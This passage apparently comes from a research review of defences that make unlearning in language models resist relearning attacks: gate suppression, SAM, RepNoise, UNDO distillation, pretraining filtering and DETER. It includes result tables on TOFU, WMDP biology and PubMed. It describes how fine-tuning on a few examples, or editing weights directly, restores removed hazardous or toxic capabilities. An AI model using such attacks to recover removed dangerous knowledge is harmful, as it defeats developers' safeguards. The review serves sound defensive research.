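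In the model that Li and colleagues examined most closely, Qwen3.5-2B with τ = −4, the selected gates were below the threshold in only 3.3 per cent of cases on the attacker's data. Their average absolute slope was 23 per cent lower than before on that data, compared with 11 per cent lower on data that the model should still handle normally. Ten passes through the attacker's data largely reopened the gates. They were then below the threshold in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the slope had regained about 70 per cent of what it had lost.

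Models can also learn through other weights when updates to some are blocked. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues used a similar method to predict which feedforward channels an attack would change most. They then blocked updates to the top 10 per cent in each layer during the attack, while keeping the overall size of each update the same. The model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block.

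### Results on unknown and known material

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on six models that had never seen the 20 invented TOFU authors, so the undefended model in each comparison was never trained on them, and there was no old mechanism to remove. They defended each model using one set of facts about these authors, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on other facts about the same authors. The score is the percentage of an answer taken up by its longest correctly predicted ending. They measured it on the attacker's training examples, so it shows how well a model learns those examples, not whether it recovers held-out facts.

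The table gives the score after five passes through the attacker's data and the highest score at any point in the attack when the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general performance.

| Model | Five passes, undefended | Five passes, GSU | Highest usable, undefended | Highest usable, GSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.33 | 12.40 | 50.08 | 27.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.41 | 19.89 | 50.75 | 3.77 |
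| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.63 | 18.03 | 53.68 | 86.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.69 | 4.44 | 6.84 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.36 | 21.81 | 66.12 | 59.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.92 | 92.85 | 98.53 | 98.39 |

The two measures can give sharply different results. In Llama-3.2-3B, GSU appears to reduce the highest usable score from 50.75 to 3.77, but after five passes the defended model scored 19.89, slightly more than the undefended one. This suggests that the defended model's general performance fell below the 90 per cent limit before it reached the higher scores, so they were excluded. A defence that makes the model fragile under fine-tuning can therefore lower the highest usable score without slowing the learning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the undefended model may have dropped below the limit before the defended one, which could explain the poor result.

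On Llama-3.2-1B, GSU improved both measures, although an earlier robust method lowered the highest usable score almost as much, to 30.52. GSU had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B. When the developer had the same facts as the attacker, GSU lowered this model's five-pass score from 90.92 to 45.08, but the highest usable score was still 96.11.

Learning curves for Qwen3.5-2B give little evidence that GSU slows learning. In a separate run, the defended model's score rose by 2.0 points during the attack, from 3.38 to 5.38, while the undefended model's rose by only 0.85, from 6.02 to 6.87. The defended model finished lower because it had started lower. Li and colleagues therefore claim a lower score within the attack they tested, not slower learning. Every result comes from a single run.

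The defence still allowed harmless training. After two passes through economics text, three defended models had almost the same loss on new economics text as the undefended ones. When Li and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-2B after this training, the defended model reached 5.06 and the undefended one 6.50.

They also tested knowledge that a model already had. After 125 attack steps on documents about hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B scored 65.4 per cent on WMDP questions without a defence, 34.1 per cent with GSU, 34.8 per cent with plain RMU and 36.4 per cent with plain NPO. Other researchers have easily reversed both RMU and NPO, so this attack was probably too weak to distinguish durable defences from fragile ones.

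### Flattening the loss around the released model

A stronger attack on the same model and benchmark appears in the work of Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They apply sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Xiao and colleagues later combined with CIR. The small change in the weights that SAM guards against stands in for an attacker's fine-tuning:

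minimise over θ: max ℓ_f(θ + δ) + c·ℓ_r(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ℓ_f is the unlearning loss on the forget set, ℓ_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and the constant c balances them. The maximum covers every change δ no longer than a fixed length ρ. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient of ℓ_f, and the first term becomes approximately

ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The added penalty discourages large gradients. If the attacker minimises −ℓ_f, the attacker's gradient has the same length as the gradient in the penalty, so reducing the penalised gradient also reduces the attacker's.

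Real attackers usually minimise cross-entropy on the forbidden answers. The NPO loss becomes almost flat once an answer is rare, so the penalty can already be small when the attacker's gradient is near its maximum. SAM can still help because it first moves the weights by the full length ρ, however small the gradient is, and then calculates the unlearning gradient at the new point. If this move partly restores the unwanted answer, the training signal returns. SAM then acts like the relearning copy in MUDMAN, but with a single short step.

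In the toy model with a gate, after one step of supervised suppression, a change of length 0.5 raises the gate from 0.05 to 0.55 and makes the gradient on the stored association about 1,300 times as large. The gradient on the gate is still 18 times larger than that, so most of the recovered signal again goes to the gate.

Fan and colleagues applied NPO to Zephyr-7B with and without SAM, then fine-tuned the models on a few examples from the forget set. They also tried a variant that uses random changes instead of the worst-case one. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

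| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 43% | 30% | 35% |
| 40 examples, 1 pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 63% | 41% | 58% |

Relearning from sixty examples brought the NPO model's accuracy close to the 65 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for the original model. With SAM, the same attack still restored most of the lost accuracy, so SAM delayed relearning but didn't prevent it. SAM's effect also depended on ρ. It helped little at 0.001 and interfered with unlearning at 0.1.

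Small random changes to the weights gave about half of SAM's protection with 20 examples and all of it with 40. In a network with billions of weights, such a change is very unlikely to reopen a particular gate, so it should restore almost none of the missing signal. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the flatter loss itself. SAM's clear advantage after three passes is more consistent with a restored signal, but nobody measured the gradient on the mechanism in either case.

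### Earlier defences and their durability

Two methods from 2024 shaped this line of work. Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) uses meta-learning to train a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Rosati and colleagues' RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material, so that an attacker has less useful structure to build on. Both aim to make the attacker's training fail, but RepNoise, if it works as intended, also damages the mechanism that produces the harmful behavior.

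RepNoise has performed poorly in later tests. In the TOFU experiments of Li and colleagues, four of the six models learned the forbidden facts slightly better after RepNoise than without any defence, as measured by the five-pass score. Llama-3.2-3B scored 23.08 with RepNoise and 19.41 without. On hazardous biology, RepNoise held accuracy to 35.7 per cent, about the same as plain RMU under the same weak attack.

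*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compared RepNoise and SAM under attacks of 40 and 500 steps, using the attacker's best result over several learning rates. This matters because a defence can look strong at one learning rate and fail at another. Both methods lost much of their protection in the longer attack. SAM also did worse than plain NPO on both WMDP subjects in the tests by Li and colleagues, although it had helped in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

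The comparison with MUDMAN used only a simplified version of TAR, so it is weak evidence about how durable the full method is. In a 2026 study of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi cite Qi and colleagues, Che and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues to support the conclusion that unlearning after pretraining is often brittle, with performance recovering after relatively little fine-tuning.

Defences that only weaken the gradient are also vulnerable to anyone who can edit the weights before training. In the GPT-2 experiment, enlarging a few key vectors brought toxic output back without any training. Similarly, an attacker who knows that a developer has pushed certain gates below a threshold could look for those gates and raise them. If the developer had removed the mechanism instead, the attacker would have nothing comparable to reconnect.

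### Why copying outputs leaves the mechanism behind

Lee and colleagues tested whether training on outputs alone can ever produce such a model. They pretrained a small language model, the reference, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. To give output training the best possible teacher, they pretrained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the reference to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages.

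For a student with token probabilities p and a teacher with probabilities q, the gradient of the copying loss with respect to each logit is p − q. As the outputs converge, this difference goes to zero for every token, not only the unwanted ones. In the experiment, the copying loss did approach zero. The reference's outputs had become like those of a model that had never learned Korean.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The reference relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. They found the same pattern when the models had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

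This comparison avoids the main weaknesses of earlier relearning studies. The oracle was never trained on the unwanted behavior, and both models start with nearly the same probabilities, so the difference in speed must come from what the reference's weights retained. This strongly supports the claim that output training can succeed while the mechanism survives. It doesn't show that the fading signal is why the mechanism survives, because the copying loss produced a strong gradient at the start and Lee and colleagues did not track where that gradient went.

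A randomly initialised network, also trained to copy the oracle, matched its outputs equally well but relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Both students ended with almost no training signal, so training neither removed the mechanism from the student that started with it nor built one in the student that started without it.

### Distillation into fresh or damaged weights

A developer normally has no oracle, since producing one requires filtering all the pretraining data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Then they trained a fresh network to copy the suppressed model, which is called distillation.

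The fresh networks resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Their robustness depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher kept 80 per cent accuracy on the retained problems and 1.3 per cent on the forgotten ones, while the RMU teacher kept 62 and 6.8 per cent and produced a less robust student. A teacher's outputs can still carry information about the forgotten ability, which a student can learn from.

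Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried to damage the old one just enough. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), first suppresses the behaviour, then changes every weight according to

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random weights

and finally trains the damaged network to copy the suppressed one. α sets how much of the old network the method discards, and β scales the random part. With α = 1 and β = 1, the student is a fresh network.

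The damage affects useful and unwanted mechanisms alike, but the repair that follows is selective. Training on the teacher's outputs provides a gradient for rebuilding the mechanisms that produce those outputs, and almost none for rebuilding a mechanism that the teacher has suppressed. The lack of signal would protect the unwanted mechanism if it were intact, but because UNDO has damaged it first, the lack of signal leaves it unrepaired.

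Weight decay can have a similar effect, but much more slowly. On the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and β = 0, so the method simply shrank every weight by a quarter. At the fine-tuning settings discussed earlier, AdamW would need about 290,000 steps to shrink an unused weight that much.

Larger values of α gave more resistance but required more repair. In the language experiment, resistance and repair rose together roughly linearly, and even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect. In arithmetic, clear gains began only at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

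The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to seven kinds of attack, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma's pretraining used. That is plausible, but nobody has shown the full benefit on a model trained for general use.

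In the personal account *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers goes further, concluding that damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, and that robust unlearning with little compute is probably impossible in dense networks. Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that distance from the original weights predicts resistance to relearning fits this view.

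The results with CIR fit it less well, because CIR resisted relearning on held-out biology questions with far less computation than distillation needs. But those tests covered a limited set of facts. Korean or multiplication involves a much larger part of a network, so there may be no way to remove a language with little computation, even if a hundred facts can be removed that way.

### Keeping the mechanism out during pretraining

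*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering pretraining data to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. The suppression argument doesn't apply to a perfectly filtered model, because it never learned the unwanted material, so it has no mechanism for a later wrapper to shield from the gradient.

Perfect filtering is hard, however, because a classifier will miss some documents and a model can piece together part of a subject from text about related ones. Stricter filtering also removes useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026) keep more of it by filtering individual tokens. In the variant that later work uses for comparison, a placeholder replaces each unwanted token, that position is excluded from the training loss, and the rest of the document remains.

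In gradient routing, developers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and mask the gradients during pretraining so that the network learns the subject only there. They can then remove that part. This solves the problem in step 4 because developers choose in advance where the mechanism will be, so they don't need a later training signal to locate it. As *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* notes, developers must know before training what they may want to remove.

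### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering leaves developers with many rejected documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of these documents to train against the unwanted subject while the model is still learning everything else. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

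They first removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the rejected documents. This step used five times the usual learning rate, or three times for the largest model. They kept separate running averages in the optimiser for the two kinds of step.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on biomedical articles from PubMed. They counted how many tokens it needed to match the loss on new PubMed text of an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned this way. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens. The table also shows how much higher each model's loss on medical exam questions was than the unfiltered model's before this fine-tuning.

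| Method | Extra medical loss, 1B model | Tokens needed, 113M model | Tokens needed, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At 1 billion parameters, relearning took 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, and 14 times as many as with filtering followed by RMU. DETER's general loss was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its advantage also grew with model size, whereas RMU added little to filtering at any size.

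Deeper initial suppression can't explain the difference, because RMU raised the medical loss more than DETER but was much easier to reverse. In another experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let the two kinds of step share running averages in a 113-million-parameter model. PubMed loss before the attack was then 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate, but recovery took almost the same number of tokens (1.62 and 1.66 times the number for filtering). Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

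### What the token count measures

The absolute numbers are small despite the ratio of 20. Two million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually reached the target loss.

The target is also fairly easy to reach. The unfiltered model was trained on web pages, not the PubMed collection, so an attacker's model can catch up partly by adapting to the style of scientific articles. This would help explain how a filtered model could match the unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens. Exam questions depend less on style, and on these DETER lost its lead over token filtering by the end of a longer attack but stayed ahead of document filtering.

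Other studies fix the length of the attack and compare what the models can do afterwards. Lee and colleagues did this with a model trained on filtered data as their standard, and Li and colleagues did it with their five-pass score. The two kinds of measure can make the same learning curves look very different. If the remaining error falls in proportion to T^(−0.2) after T tokens, a model that needs 20 times as many tokens to reach a given error will have only about 1.8 times the error of the other model after equal training. The 20-fold figure for DETER therefore can't be compared directly with the percentages in the UNDO or GSU studies.

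Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune on PubMed, as Rathi and Radford had already done to attack filtered models. Like Rosati and colleagues, from whom they take the idea, they count the training needed to reach a fixed loss. Reporting the whole curve, on both text and questions, would help someone deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker may care about a level of skill well above or below the chosen target.

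### A persistent signal, or an obstacle to learning

DETER provides some of the more direct evidence on whether a lasting training signal matters. In the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six alternatives. One of them, truncated gradient ascent, is the same method except that it stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below that of a uniform guess. Plain gradient ascent gave a better trade-off between resistance and general loss than any of the six, including the truncated version.

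This result would follow from the suppression argument if the extra signal keeps changing the mechanism. But the comparison used only one fine-tuning seed, and the advantage may depend on the setting. Gradient ascent after pretraining quickly ruins a model, as in the TOFU experiments. Here, each ascent step was followed by 50 steps of ordinary training, which could repair damage to other abilities but did little to repair the medical mechanism because the ordinary data contained little medicine.

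At 113 million parameters, suppression also made relearning harder without filtering, but the trade-off was much worse. Without filtering, the same training run alternately teaches the unwanted material and suppresses it. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives by keeping the knowledge and learning when not to show it, which would again be a wrapper.

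Starting suppression later also made the 521-million-parameter model more resistant to relearning. With the same number of ascent steps, suppression gave 16 times the resistance of filtering when it began after 60 per cent of pretraining, compared with 13.5 times when it began immediately. The late start did more harm to biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so ascent damages features they share.

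DETER resists relearning far more than the filtered baseline, and removing a mechanism that filtering had already kept out can't fully explain the difference. Filtering is imperfect, so some of DETER's advantage may come from suppressing medical knowledge that slipped through. The rest would have to come from an obstacle to learning, such as features that make medical text harder to represent or weights that respond poorly to the attacker's gradient. PEARL's resistance also needs explaining, because it made a model harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved. Glarou and Jaggi leave the cause open and propose comparing the models' internal representations to find out whether DETER leaves less medical knowledge behind or organises it differently.
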